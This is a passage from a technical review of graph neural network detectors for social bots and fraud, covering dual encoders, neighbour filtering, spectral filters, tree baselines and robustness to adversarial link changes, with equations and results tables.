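When He and colleagues removed an encoder, they also removed the pre-training tasks that depend on it. The 0.89 and 0.83 points therefore measure the combined effect of the graph-agnostic encoder, ego-based reconstruction and the consistency loss. On MGTAB, the model without the consistency loss scored 90.41%, slightly below the 90.69% of the model without the graph-agnostic encoder. The second encoder apparently helped there only when pre-training had aligned it with the graph-aware one. On TwiBot-20, it added about 0.3 points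 without the alignment and 0.9 with it.

A comparison with a dual encoder trained directly on labels, without pre-training, is missing. *CSC* comes close, with a graph component that joins the output of GraphSAGE to that of an MLP. Compared with GraphSAGE alone, this raised F1 by 0.2 points on TwiBot-20 and lowered it by 0.25 points on TwiBot-22. Since GraphSAGE already keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, a second path adds little. RGT and the BotRGCN network also take in the account's own representation at each round, so much of BotHP's gain probably comes from how it trains the encoders and less from having two.

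Without the graph-aware encoder, the model uses only account features and no links. This feature-only version beat the GCN by 2.1 points on TwiBot-20 but scored 0.8 points below it on MGTAB. This matches the theory that averaging does harm when bots and humans have nearly the same mix of neighbours. The full model beat the feature-only version by 2.1 points on TwiBot-20 and 4.3 on MGTAB, so even TwiBot-20's links are useful to a model that can adjust how it uses them.

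On MGTAB, a GCN leads a feature-only network by less than one point, which is further reason to doubt the dataset's apparent homophily. Its accounts have about 140 link ends each, so if its adjusted homophily really were 0.79, averaging over neighbours should separate bots from humans almost perfectly. The small lead is much easier to explain if the 0.92 mostly reflects links between humans.

### Pulling the representations together or pushing them apart

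He and colleagues want the graph-aware encoder to capture what an account has in common with its neighbours and the graph-agnostic encoder to capture what is unique to it. Yet the consistency loss pushes the two towards the same output. The design would fail if the outputs became identical for every account. Because the graph-agnostic encoder has no access to links, the graph-aware output would then contain nothing beyond the account's own features, and any weighting in the fusion step would give the same result.

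The pressure on the two encoders to agree is also strongest for camouflaged bots, the accounts that matter most. With the one-number representations used above, the first term of the loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for an openly clustered bot and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for a camouflaged one. To agree, the graph-aware encoder could learn to rely more on the bot's own features, which would help to detect it, or the graph-agnostic encoder could learn to treat the bot's features as typical of an account with human neighbours, which would hide it. The loss is symmetrical, so it favours neither change.

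BotHP takes this loss from Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *From Canonical Correlation Analysis to Self-supervised Graph Neural Networks* (2021). They created two versions of a graph by randomly deleting links and masking features, and passed both through the same GNN. They show that the loss trains the GNN to keep what the two versions share and discard what differs, which is harmless when the differences are random noise. BotHP's two versions differ in whether they include an account's neighbours, so the loss may discard the best evidence of camouflage.

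Even so, removing the loss lowered performance by 0.55 points on TwiBot-20 and 1.11 on MGTAB. One plausible reason is that the fusion step adds the two representations. If the tenth number stands for posting frequency in one vector and account age in the other, their sum is hard to interpret, and alignment prevents this. The loss may also pass information between the encoders, much as GLNN gains from imitating a GCN. Because the loss applies only during pre-training, the encoders' representations can diverge again once BotHP starts to learn from labels.

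If the loss is needed mainly to give the two vectors common coordinates, joining the vectors end to end should make it less necessary. MVGE joined its representations this way, and this beat both summing and averaging them on all six datasets that Lin and colleagues tested. BotHP joins its vectors for the prototypes but not for the classifier, and its ablation does not test joining them for the classifier.

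He and colleagues give one piece of evidence that the encoders remain distinct. In both datasets, the graph-agnostic encoder's outputs vary significantly more from account to account than the graph-aware encoder's, and the gap is larger on TwiBot-20. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern in MVGE. But averaging over neighbours reduces variation, including noise, almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues also rescale every column to the same spread before comparing two versions. If BotHP does this too, two encoders whose outputs differed only in spread would count as agreeing perfectly.

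AM-GCN avoids the conflict by using separate vectors for the two purposes. One vector holds information specific to the links, another holds information specific to the features, and a shared one holds what they have in common. One constraint makes the two versions of the shared vector similar, and another makes each specific vector statistically independent of the shared one. In BotHP, each encoder's single output has to serve both purposes.

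Duan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BotDMM*, take the opposite approach to He and colleagues and push the two representations apart. Their detector sorts accounts into humans, traditional bots and bots driven by large language models. Its content channel processes the account's profile, statistics and posts. Its structure channel adds information from neighbours, weighted by attention, to the same features. BotDMM then subtracts from each vector part of what it shares with the other. For a content vector $\tilde c$ and a structure vector $\tilde s$:

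$$\bar c = \tilde c - \beta\,\frac{\tilde s}{\lVert\tilde s\rVert}\cos(\tilde c,\tilde s), \qquad \bar s = \tilde s - \beta\,\frac{\tilde c}{\lVert\tilde c\rVert}\cos(\tilde c,\tilde s)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. $\beta$ controls how much BotDMM subtracts. Duan and colleagues tried 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and found that 0.5 worked best. They suggest that a stronger constraint separates the vectors too much and destroys useful shared information.

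The formula points to another explanation. If both vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $\rho$ before the subtraction, their cosine afterwards is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1 - 2\beta + \beta^2\rho^2)}{1 - 2\beta\rho^2 + \beta^2\rho^2}$$

| $\beta$ | Cosine afterwards if it was 0.60 before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −0.60 |

Because the constraint reduces the overlap from both sides at once, a setting of 0.5 already makes the vectors almost perpendicular. At 1 they are as strongly related as at the start, but with the sign reversed. This may be why both extremes did worse.

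The constraint contributed little in either case. Without it, accuracy fell from 88.33% to 88.00%, a difference of four accounts among about 1,180. Accuracy was 87.32% with only the content channel and 87.15% with only the structure channel. It fell most, to 86.48%, without a feature that represents the meaning of each post as a small graph of concepts. Duan and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.31 between the content and structure representations as a sign that the separation works, but they give no figure for a model without the constraint to compare it with.

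BotDMM also has a loss that does the reverse. It trains an extra small network on each channel so that the two outputs for one account are more alike than those for different accounts. The two goals are compatible because vectors can be perpendicular and still contain the same information. For example, if the content vector is $(x, 0)$ and the structure vector is $(0, x)$, they are perpendicular for every account, but each can be computed from the other. A perpendicular structure vector may therefore add nothing to the content vector, and two similar vectors may still differ in the detail that identifies a bot. Removing each encoder in turn and measuring how much accuracy falls, and for which accounts, tests more directly whether both are necessary.

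### Conditions that the tests leave out

Neither BotHP nor BotDMM has separate results for camouflaged bots. Grouping BotHP's test bots by node homophily would show whether the gain of 14 accounts on TwiBot-20 came from well-hidden bots or from ones that were already close to the decision boundary. He and colleagues also did not test BotHP on TwiBot-22, where bots are rarer and their neighbours differ less from those of humans, or check whether the prototypes correspond to real botnets. Accuracy on MGTAB rose and then fell as they increased the number of prototypes, but this does not show what the clusters contain.

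A second encoder also makes the model larger. Comparing BotHP with a model of the same total size that has two graph-aware encoders would show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the graph and how much from having more parameters. Lin and colleagues ran a version of this control by replacing MVGE's linear encoder with a GCN. The linear encoder performed better, but they tested on graphs of documents and web pages rather than accounts.

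The bots driven by language models in BotDMM's main test are partly artificial. Duan and colleagues took 3,000 bots from TwiBot-20 and replaced their profiles and posts with text from Chirper.ai, a platform where language models run the accounts. They also rewired the accounts' links to simulate change over time. Because this class's text comes from a different platform than the text of the other two classes, a detector could learn to tell the platforms apart. On BotSim-24, a dataset built from Reddit with 1,907 humans and 1,000 bots run by AI agents, BotDMM scored 95.4%, against 90.8% for the next best model. The reported scores are consistent with a test set of 262 accounts, which would make the lead 12 accounts.

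In all of these experiments, the accounts do not change while the detectors learn. An operator who knows that a detector falls back on the profile when the links look ordinary has a reason to disguise both, like the bot with a fused value of 0.05 in the table above. Operators may also be able to exploit pre-training, since it learns from every account on the platform, including new ones they create to influence the clusters. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that BotDMM does not model how bots driven by language models choose whom to connect with. *CSC* notes that its fixed prototypes may miss camouflage that changes over time.

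## Detectors that sort, reweight or filter neighbours

A dual encoder protects an account's own features by processing them in a separate network. Other detectors change how they use the neighbours. Some drop neighbours that look dissimilar, and some keep every neighbour but process each class differently. Others learn to subtract neighbours' features as well as add them, or filter the features by how much linked accounts agree.

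### Dropping and adding edges

CARE-GNN, which Dou and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes dissimilar neighbours before it averages the rest. A small MLP first predicts each account's label from the account's own features. The distance between accounts $i$ and $j$ is the gap between their predictions:

$$D(i,j) = \left|\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_i)) - \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_j))\right|$$

The similarity of accounts $i$ and $j$ is $1 - D(i,j)$. For each type of edge, CARE-GNN ranks an account's neighbours by similarity and keeps only the top share $p$. It averages the representations of the remaining neighbours, weights the average for each edge type by that type's $p$, and adds the results to the account's own representation.

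Each share $p$ starts at 0.5 and changes during training through a simple form of reinforcement learning. After each pass through the data, CARE-GNN lowers $p$ by 0.02 if the average distance between fraudulent accounts and their selected neighbours has grown, and raises it by 0.02 otherwise. The adjustment stops once rises and falls have roughly balanced over ten passes. The rule therefore depends on how similar the predictions are, not on whether the detector is becoming more accurate.

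Because the MLP uses only an account's own features, the selection can fail for the accounts that most need it. Suppose a bot on the example platform has ten neighbours, of which CARE-GNN keeps half. Two are obvious bots, which the MLP scores 0.9, and eight are ordinary-looking humans, which it scores 0.1. If the bot scores 0.9, CARE-GNN keeps both bots and three humans, so the share of bots rises from 20% to 40%. If the bot has disguised its profile and scores 0.1, CARE-GNN keeps five humans and drops both bots. The selection has then made the bot's neighbourhood look exactly like a typical human's.

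With 40% of the labels for training, CARE-GNN reached a ROC AUC of 75.7 on the Yelp reviews and 89.7 on the Amazon reviewers. GraphSAGE, which keeps every neighbour, scored 54.0 and 75.3. Dou and colleagues conclude that filtering neighbours is critical when many are dissimilar. Later comparisons do not reproduce the gap between the two models, mainly because GraphSAGE scored much higher in them.

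HOFA (Ye et al., 2023) instead adds edges linking each account to those whose MLP representations are most similar to its own.

### Processing neighbours by class

Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection*, argue that a detector should distinguish dissimilar neighbours from similar ones rather than exclude them. They object to exclusion because choosing which neighbours to drop depends on predicted labels, so prediction errors accumulate, and because editing a graph with millions of nodes takes a lot of computation.

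They attribute the harm done by ordinary aggregation to its use of one matrix for all neighbours. If a fraudster has $m$ ordinary neighbours and $n$ fraudulent ones, a GNN that multiplies all of them by the same matrix $W$ gives them a total influence of $(m+n)W$. Since $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, ordinary neighbours mostly determine the learned $W$. With a separate matrix for each class, the influence is $mW_1 + nW_2$, and the network can learn to give a few fraudulent neighbours a large effect.

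Their method, called PMP, sorts an account's neighbours into known fraudsters, known ordinary accounts and accounts without a training label. One round computes

$$h_i' = f(h_i) + \sum_{j \in N_{\text{fr}}(i)} h_j W_{\text{fr},i} + \sum_{j \in N_{\text{be}}(i)} h_j W_{\text{be},i} + \sum_{j \in N_{\text{un}}(i)} h_j W_{\text{un},i}$$

Here $f$ transforms the account's own representation, and the three sums cover its fraudulent, ordinary ("benign") and unlabelled neighbours. Small networks generate $W_{\text{fr},i}$ and $W_{\text{be},i}$ from the account's own representation, so each account has its own pair. The matrix for unlabelled neighbours is a blend of the two:

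$$W_{\text{un},i} = \alpha_i W_{\text{fr},i} + (1-\alpha_i) W_{\text{be},i}$$

Another small network calculates $\alpha_i$, a number between 0 and 1, again from the account's own representation. If $\alpha_i$ is 0.9, PMP treats all of that account's unlabelled neighbours almost as it would treat fraudsters. PMP cannot use $\alpha_i$ to treat one unlabelled neighbour as a fraudster and another as an ordinary account, because $\alpha_i$ is the same for both.

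Zhuo and colleagues compared PMP with eleven other models on the same data, using 40% of the nodes for training, 20% for tuning and 40% for testing. They tuned every model and repeated each run ten times. The table shows ROC AUC. T-Finance is a graph of transactions between accounts, and T-Social is a graph of friendships among 5.8 million users.

| Model | Treatment of neighbours | Yelp | Amazon | T-Finance | T-Social |
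|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Averages them with the account itself | 59.8 | 83.7 | 93.3 | 76.0 |
| GraphSAGE | Keeps all, with own features separate | 89.4 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| CARE-GNN | Drops dissimilar ones | 76.2 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 78.9 |
| PC-GNN | Samples a selection of them | 79.9 | 95.9 | 92.1 | 89.0 |
| GHRN | Removes edges it judges cross-class | 90.6 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 90.6 |
| BWGNN | Filters by frequency | 90.5 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
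| PMP | Keeps all, processed by class | 94.0 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 99.6 |

CARE-GNN scored lower than GraphSAGE on all four graphs, by 13 points on Yelp and 15 on T-Social. Its Yelp score, 76.2, is close to the 75.7 that Dou and colleagues reported, but GraphSAGE's is 35 points higher than the score they reported for it. Dou and colleagues had given all models the same settings and merged all edge types for GraphSAGE, which may explain part of the difference. *Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer For Graph Fraud Detection* (2026) also reports lower scores for CARE-GNN than for GraphSAGE on Yelp (77.2 against 80.9), Amazon and T-Finance.

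The results are weaker evidence against excluding neighbours in general. GHRN, which removes edges, beat GraphSAGE on three of the four graphs and lost on T-Social. PMP beat both, but it differs from GHRN in more than its treatment of dissimilar neighbours.

Zhuo and colleagues added the parts of PMP to GraphSAGE one at a time to see which ones matter. Using separate matrices for fraudulent, ordinary and unlabelled neighbours raised the AUC on Yelp from 89.4 to 93.2. Blending the matrix for unlabelled neighbours raised it to 93.5, and generating the matrices for each account raised it to 94.0. Most of the gain on Yelp therefore came from separating neighbours by label.

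If PMP works because of known labels, its advantage should shrink when few neighbours have them. Zhuo and colleagues also trained every model on 1% of the nodes. The labelled-neighbour columns show each graph's average number of links multiplied by the share of nodes used for training.

| Graph | Labelled neighbours, 40% | PMP's lead over GraphSAGE, 40% | Labelled neighbours, 1% | PMP's lead over GraphSAGE, 1% |
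|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 67 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Amazon | 296 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| T-Finance | 431 | 2.1 | 11 | 1.3 |
| T-Social | 10 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 8.3 |

PMP's lead shrank on Yelp, as expected, but grew on T-Social, although most accounts there had no labelled neighbour. Some of its advantage must therefore come from its other parts. With 1% of the labels, PMP also lost first place on Amazon to FAGCN and on T-Finance to H2-FDetector, a detector that classifies edges.

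The one test on a company's own data used a month of transactions from Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company, where 0.54% of nodes were fraudulent. With 40% of the labels, PMP had the best macro F1 (82.4, against 80.8 for the next best), but with 1% of the labels BWGNN beat it (81.5 to 79.7). None of these comparisons tested PMP on Twitter bots. In TwiBot-20, where 95% of accounts have no label, PMP would put nearly every neighbour in the blended group.

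### Sorting edges by guessed labels

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-channel Heterophilic Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection*, sort all the neighbours, including the unlabelled ones. Their detector, DHMP, trains a classifier to predict whether an edge joins two accounts of the same class. For accounts $u$ and $v$ it computes

$$\kappa_{uv} = \tanh\left(W_h\,[\,h_u \,\|\, h_v \,\|\, (h_u - h_v)\,]\right)$$

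where the double bars mean joining vectors end to end. Training pushes $\kappa_{uv}$ towards −1 for edges between accounts of the same class and towards +1 for the others. DHMP uses the predictions to split the graph in two. In the same-class graph it multiplies neighbours' features by a matrix $W_f$, and in the cross-class graph by $I - W_f$, so whatever one channel weakens the other tends to keep. It then combines the two results, together with the difference between them.

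DHMP's ablation comes closest to testing exclusion directly, because one version keeps only the neighbours that the edge classifier predicts are in the same class. The table shows ROC AUC. FDCompCN is a graph of 5,317 Chinese companies, some of which committed financial-statement fraud.

| Version of DHMP | Yelp | Amazon | FDCompCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbours in one channel | 84.6 | 82.5 | 51.5 |
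| Only predicted same-class neighbours | 82.4 | 81.1 | 50.2 |
| Only predicted cross-class neighbours | 83.4 | 84.9 | 48.4 |
| Both kinds, in separate channels | 91.8 | 92.3 | 61.4 |

Excluding the predicted cross-class neighbours worked slightly worse than mixing all neighbours together, and much worse than using both kinds separately. This supports Zhuo and colleagues, but the one-channel versions also lacked the module that combines the channels, and on Amazon they all did worse than a plain MLP, which scored 87.8. On Yelp, the MLP and CARE-GNN both scored 77.4, so neighbour selection seems to have been no better than ignoring the links.

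DHMP beat the best of thirteen other models by 1.1 points on Yelp, 0.4 on Amazon and 0.6 on FDCompCN. The comparison did not include PMP, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues do not state how they divided the data, so the published scores are not enough to rank the two methods.

Sorting edges is circular because it depends on the account classes that the detector is supposed to predict. With two classes, a perfect edge classifier and one labelled account would be enough to label every account connected to it, directly or indirectly, by keeping the label across each same-class edge and reversing it across each cross-class edge. Predicting the edges is therefore as hard as finding the bots. A model that guesses each account's class correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, sorts only about 75% of the edges correctly (0.85² + 0.15²).

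The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because when a bot's profile misleads the model, the model will tend to misjudge all of that bot's edges. CARE-GNN and DHMP both have this problem. PMP avoids it for neighbours whose labels it knows, but its blend for the others depends on the account's own features.

### Training unlike accounts apart

BotSCL, the Twitter bot detector of Wu and colleagues, does not sort edges into groups. It gives each neighbour a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature, and a negative weight subtracts the neighbour's value instead of adding it. Before averaging, BotSCL applies a learned linear transformation to the representations. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the transformed values of one feature for two linked accounts, its formula for the weight simplifies to

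$$\alpha_{ij} = \tanh(c\,a_i a_j)$$

where $c$ is a learned number for that feature.

Suppose each account has a single feature, 1 for bots and −1 for humans, which the transformation leaves unchanged, and $c = 1$. A bot gives its human neighbours a weight of −0.76, so each contributes −0.76 × −1 = 0.76. Its bot neighbours also contribute 0.76 each. Whoever its neighbours are, the bot ends up at 1.76 after adding its own value, and by the same calculation a human ends up at −1.76. Links to humans can no longer hide the bot. But a bot with a disguised value of −1 also ends up at −1.76, even if all its neighbours are obvious bots, because its own value determines the sign. With many features, the weights can draw on more evidence, but they still depend on how the two accounts look.

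The labels enter through the training objective, a supervised contrastive loss. BotSCL makes two altered copies of the graph, by swapping features among training accounts of the same class and by deleting random edges. It then trains the network so that accounts of the same class have similar representations across the two copies and accounts of different classes do not. For account $i$ in one copy, the loss is

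$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{N_{y_i}} \sum_{j:\,y_j = y_i} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i, z_j')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_i, z_k')/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the account's representation, $z_j'$ is account $j$'s representation in the other copy, and $N_{y_i}$ is the number of sampled accounts in the class of $i$. The setting $\tau$ is 0.07, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences. Suppose the sample contains one bot and one human. If a bot's cosine similarity is 0.9 with the bot and 0.5 with the human, the loss is 0.003. If the two similarities are equal, it is 0.69, and if they are reversed, it is 5.7. The comparison includes accounts with no link between them, so the loss can bring together bots from distant parts of the network. After this training, a simple linear classifier uses the network's input and output together.

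Wu and colleagues tested BotSCL using the standard splits of both TwiBot datasets. On TwiBot-20, it reached 87.3% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for RGT. On TwiBot-22, it reached 82.4%, compared with 80.0% for the next best model, and its F1 score for bots was 61.5, compared with 57.5 for BotRGCN.

BotSCL's F1 lead may come partly from flagging more accounts. In TwiBot-22, it found 60% of the bots, compared with 47% for BotRGCN, but 63% of the accounts it flagged were bots, compared with 75% for BotRGCN. Its final classifier weights bots more heavily than humans in training, which tends to result in finding more bots but wrongly flagging more humans.

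The ablation results are consistent with this. Removing negative weights lowered accuracy on TwiBot-22 by only 0.3 points, but F1 by 8. Performance fell further when Wu and colleagues replaced the model's loss function with the usual classification loss. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on TwiBot-20 and 2.3 on TwiBot-22, and F1 on TwiBot-22 fell by 15.

### Filtering by frequency

Subtracting a neighbour is a simple case of high-pass filtering, which other detectors apply to the whole graph. Suppose every account has the same number of links and each has one value $x_i$. The graph Laplacian $L$ is the operation that compares each account with its neighbours:

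$$(Lx)_i = x_i - \text{average of } x_j \text{ over the neighbours of } i$$

A pattern of values has frequency $\lambda$ if the difference between each account's value and its neighbours' average is $\lambda$ times the account's own value. Frequencies run from 0, where linked accounts have the same value, to 2, where every neighbour has the opposite value, as in the toy graph of Ma and colleagues. At 1, the neighbours' values average to zero, so the average gives no information about the account. Higher frequencies therefore represent more disagreement between neighbours.

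Any set of features is a sum of such patterns, and a filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Averaging over neighbours multiplies a pattern by $1-\lambda$, so it preserves agreement, nearly erases patterns with $\lambda$ near 1 and reverses the sign of complete disagreement. If a bot with value 1 has only human neighbours with value 0, the average is 0 but the difference is 1, so a high-pass filter detects it. If all its neighbours are also bots, the average is 1 and the difference is 0, so only the average reveals it. A network that keeps an account's own features and its neighbours' average as separate inputs can calculate the difference itself, so it can do some of what a frequency filter does.

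BWGNN, a fraud detector from 2022, uses several filters at once. Each has the form $(\lambda/2)^p(1-\lambda/2)^q$, up to a constant, and responds most strongly at $\lambda = 2p/(p+q)$. With $p+q=2$, the three filters peak at 0, 1 and 2. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HW-GNN*, argue that filters fitted to the whole range can miss the narrow bands where bots stand out. Their detector adds five bell-shaped windows, each centred on a learned frequency $\omega_s$ with a learned width $\sigma_s$:

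$$G_s(\lambda) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda-\omega_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2}$$

HW-GNN builds each filter from a few fixed curves and weights each curve by how much it overlaps with a window. An extra term in the loss pulls the centres of the windows towards a target, $\bar\omega = 2(1-h_{\text{edge}})$, which rises as the graph's edge homophily falls.

This target has the same weakness as edge homophily. On the example platform, where $h_{\text{edge}}$ is 0.84, the target is 0.32, so the windows move towards agreement even though 80% of the bots' links go to humans. If the bots stopped linking to one another, the target would rise only to 0.40. When every account has the same number of links, the formula gives the average frequency of the labels, with bots written as 1 and humans as −1. Much of that label pattern is a constant part, which reflects only the fact that most accounts are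 human. Without it, the average frequency is 1 minus the adjusted homophily, or 0.89 on this platform. A corrected target would therefore place the windows close to 1, where links reveal little.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of HW-GNN with 13 other models on five datasets. The best version for each dataset had an F1 score 1.6 points above the strongest competitor's on TwiBot-20, 1.9 on TwiBot-22 and 1.3 on MGTAB. The homophily target added 2.1, 1.5 and 0.6 points on these datasets, while using one window instead of several lowered the score by 3.7 to 7.1 points, so the filters matter more than the link to homophily.

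HW-GNN's largest gain, about 10 points, was on T-Social. Its results on T-Social and T-Finance are hard to compare with other work, because its accuracy on T-Finance is at most about 90%, while a detector that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate if the test set had the dataset's class balance. The comparison also omits BotSCL, whose published F1 on TwiBot-22 (61.5) is almost the same as HW-GNN's (62.0).

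*Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (He, Gan and Yu, 2026) presents DPF-GFD, a detector that filters two graphs. The first path applies BWGNN's filters to the original graph. The second ignores the original links, connects each node to the nodes with the most similar features, and smooths the features over this new graph. An MLP combines the two outputs, and XGBoost makes the final classification. XGBoost is a tree ensemble that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

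Following more humans does not change the similarity graph, unless an account's link counts are among the features. But an account with a disguised profile will have ordinary users as its nearest neighbours in that graph. The second path therefore resists relation camouflage but not feature camouflage.

He, Gan and Yu tested nine GNNs on the same splits and tuned them by random search. They also ran XGBoost on the original features without the links. The table shows AUPRC. FFSD contains credit card transactions, Elliptic contains Bitcoin transactions and DGraph contains borrowers.

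| Model | FDCompCN | FFSD | Elliptic | DGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 17.6 | 42.4 | 35.3 | 3.1 |
| PC-GNN | 30.5 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| PMP | 16.8 | 37.7 | 48.2 | 3.3 |
| Best of the nine GNNs | 30.5 | 51.0 | 63.7 | 3.4 |
| XGBoost without links | 42.5 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 2.7 |
| DPF-GFD | 45.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 3.5 |

XGBoost without links beat every GNN on three of the four datasets, and DPF-GFD improved on it by less than three points. Most of DPF-GFD's lead over the GNNs therefore comes from the trees and the features. PMP, which had the best results in its own paper, did worse than a plain GCN on two datasets. It beat PC-GNN, which selects neighbours, on three datasets but clearly lost to it on FDCompCN, so this comparison does not settle the dispute about excluding neighbours either.

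### Tree ensembles on averaged features

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *GADBench*, had already questioned whether specialised networks were necessary. They compared 29 models on ten datasets with naturally occurring anomalies, both with plentiful labels and with only 100 per graph. Two of the models were tree ensembles that use links in the simplest way. They aggregate each node's neighbours' features over several rounds with no learned parameters, join the results to the node's own features, and give everything to the trees:

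$$\text{score}(i) = \text{Trees}\left(\left[h_i^{(0)} \,\|\, h_i^{(1)} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_i^{(L)}\right]\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is the node's own features and $h_i^{(l)}$ is the result of the $l$-th round. These ensembles, RF-Graph and XGB-Graph, performed best overall. Tang and colleagues also found that most standard GNNs were unsuitable for the task and that specialised ones needed tuning to do well.

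The method keeps a node's own features and the results of each round of aggregation separate, following the principle that Zhu and colleagues set out for H2GCN. It does not sort neighbours by class. The trees can use a neighbourhood feature for some nodes and ignore it for others, depending on the node's other feature values.

Aggregation does not always help tree models. *BRACE* (2026), which compiles GADBench's results, reports that models without links scored at most 7.0 in AUPRC on T-Social, while trees that used links scored between 40.6 and 58.2. On Yelp, however, trees with aggregated neighbours scored at most 24.8, below the 27.4 of the best model without links. A likely reason is that GADBench's aggregation merges Yelp's edge types. Edges between reviews by the same user, the most informative type in Dou and colleagues' measurements, make up only about 1% of all edges, so an average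 over all neighbours gives them almost no weight.

Comparisons from 2026 give conflicting results on whether trees still lead. SAGAD beat XGB-Graph on average over GADBench's ten graphs, but that result comes from the paper that proposed SAGAD. In the experiments of He, Gan and Yu, trees that used no links beat all nine GNNs on most datasets. On FDCompCN the trees scored 42.5, compared with about 10.5 for random ranking. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had reported a ROC AUC of 50.6 for XGBoost on the same dataset, no better than guessing. Such a large difference suggests that at least one team set up the trees badly.

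Newer fraud benchmarks also give less support to PMP than its own paper does. *FinFraudBench* (2026) compared it with two other recent detectors, ConsisGAD and GAAP, on a balanced test sample of credit card data. GAAP caught 44% of the frauds, PMP 40% and ConsisGAD 31%.

Work on Twitter bots mostly lacks the comparison with trees. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included a tree ensemble on aggregated features among their baselines. Such a baseline would take little compute to run. Hays and colleagues got 82% accuracy on TwiBot-20 from a single question about verified status, which suggests that the baseline could be hard to beat.

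## Tests against deliberate changes to connections and content

Researchers tested the detectors described so far on accounts that did not react to them, but real operators do. *Grad* (2025), which presents a fraud detector, describes organised groups that adapt their camouflage to a platform's detection methods and leave only a faint signal. Most evidence on how GNNs perform against such adaptation comes from research on adversarial robustness, which measures how far accuracy falls when someone deliberately alters a model's input.

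### Why harmful changes usually add dissimilar neighbours

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, connected this research to heterophily. They analyse a simplified GNN that averages twice over each node and its neighbours and has no non-linear step. They assume that a node's features point to its class, that a share $h$ of its neighbours belong to that class, and that the other classes divide the rest equally. The harm done by a change is the drop in the node's margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. The model misclassifies a node whose margin is negative.

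With $k$ classes and $h$ of at least $1/k$, they prove that a single change lowers the margin only if it reduces homophily, either by adding a link to a node of another class or by removing one to a node of the same class. Changing the node's own links also does more harm than changing its neighbours' links. However, not every change that reduces homophily does harm. When Ma and colleagues added many patterned cross-class links to Cora, a retrained GCN eventually became more accurate.

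On graphs with lower homophily, whether a new link does harm depends on its type and on how many links its two nodes have. With two classes and ten links on each node, the proof gives a threshold homophily of 0.4. Below that, new links within a class do the harm, because the model has learned to classify nodes from mostly dissimilar neighbours. The threshold is lower if the node at the other end of the new link has fewer links, and there is no threshold if that node has only one.

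Zhu and colleagues checked this with Nettack, an automated method that searches for the changes most likely to make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. With one change per node on five graphs, Nettack found 587 effective changes, 586 of which added a link. On the three homophilic citation networks, every effective change reduced homophily. On the other two graphs, only 50% and 65% reduced it when measured by the nodes' true classes, but every one joined nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes. The damage depends on the class a neighbour appears to have, so a link to a bot that the detector takes for a human does the same damage as a link to a human.

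### How much a node's own features can limit the harm

Another of their theorems concerns the separation of a node's own features from its neighbours', which H2GCN had introduced to cope with heterophily. It considers a layer that gives the node's own features a chosen weight $\alpha$:

$$h_i = \alpha\,x_i + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the neighbours of } i$$

A plain average over a node and its ten neighbours amounts to $\alpha = 1/11$. If homophily exceeds $1/k$, any larger $\alpha$ makes a harmful change lower the margin by less. For two classes and $d$ links per node, the proof's formula for the loss from one harmful link, starting from a margin of 1, simplifies to

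$$\frac{1-\alpha}{d\,\left|\alpha+(1-\alpha)(2h-1)\right|}$$

The numerator is the weight on the neighbours, and the expression between the bars is the distance left between the two classes after averaging. Dividing the margin by this loss gives the number of harmful links that would reduce the margin to zero. The table gives this number for a node with ten links.

| Weight on the node's own features | Homophily 0.8 | Homophily 0.2 |
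|---|---|---|
| 1/11 (plain average) | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 34 |

At a homophily of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 is worse than the plain average because the node's own features and its neighbours' average point in opposite directions and partly cancel out. This is why the theorem requires higher homophily. A network that receives the two as separate inputs can avoid this by subtracting one from the other.

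The theorem also assumes that every node's own features reveal its class. It therefore applies to a bot that disguises its links but not its profile. If the profile imitates a human's, a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to misleading features.

### Accuracy after targeted changes

For the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change as many links at each target node as the node already had. They left the features unchanged and trained every model on the altered graph. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target nodes before and after the attack. FB100 is a network of Facebook friendships with two classes, and Snap is a sample of a patent network with a homophily of 0.13. GNNGuard is a defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes.

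| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83 → 18 | 73 → 21 | 56 → 0 | 31 → 2 |
| GPR-GNN | 82 → 22 | 68 → 24 | 57 → 3 | 28 → 4 |
| FAGCN | 83 → 26 | 71 → 26 | 58 → 6 | 29 → 8 |
| GraphSAGE | 82 → 37 | 71 → 32 | 60 → 34 | 24 → 17 |
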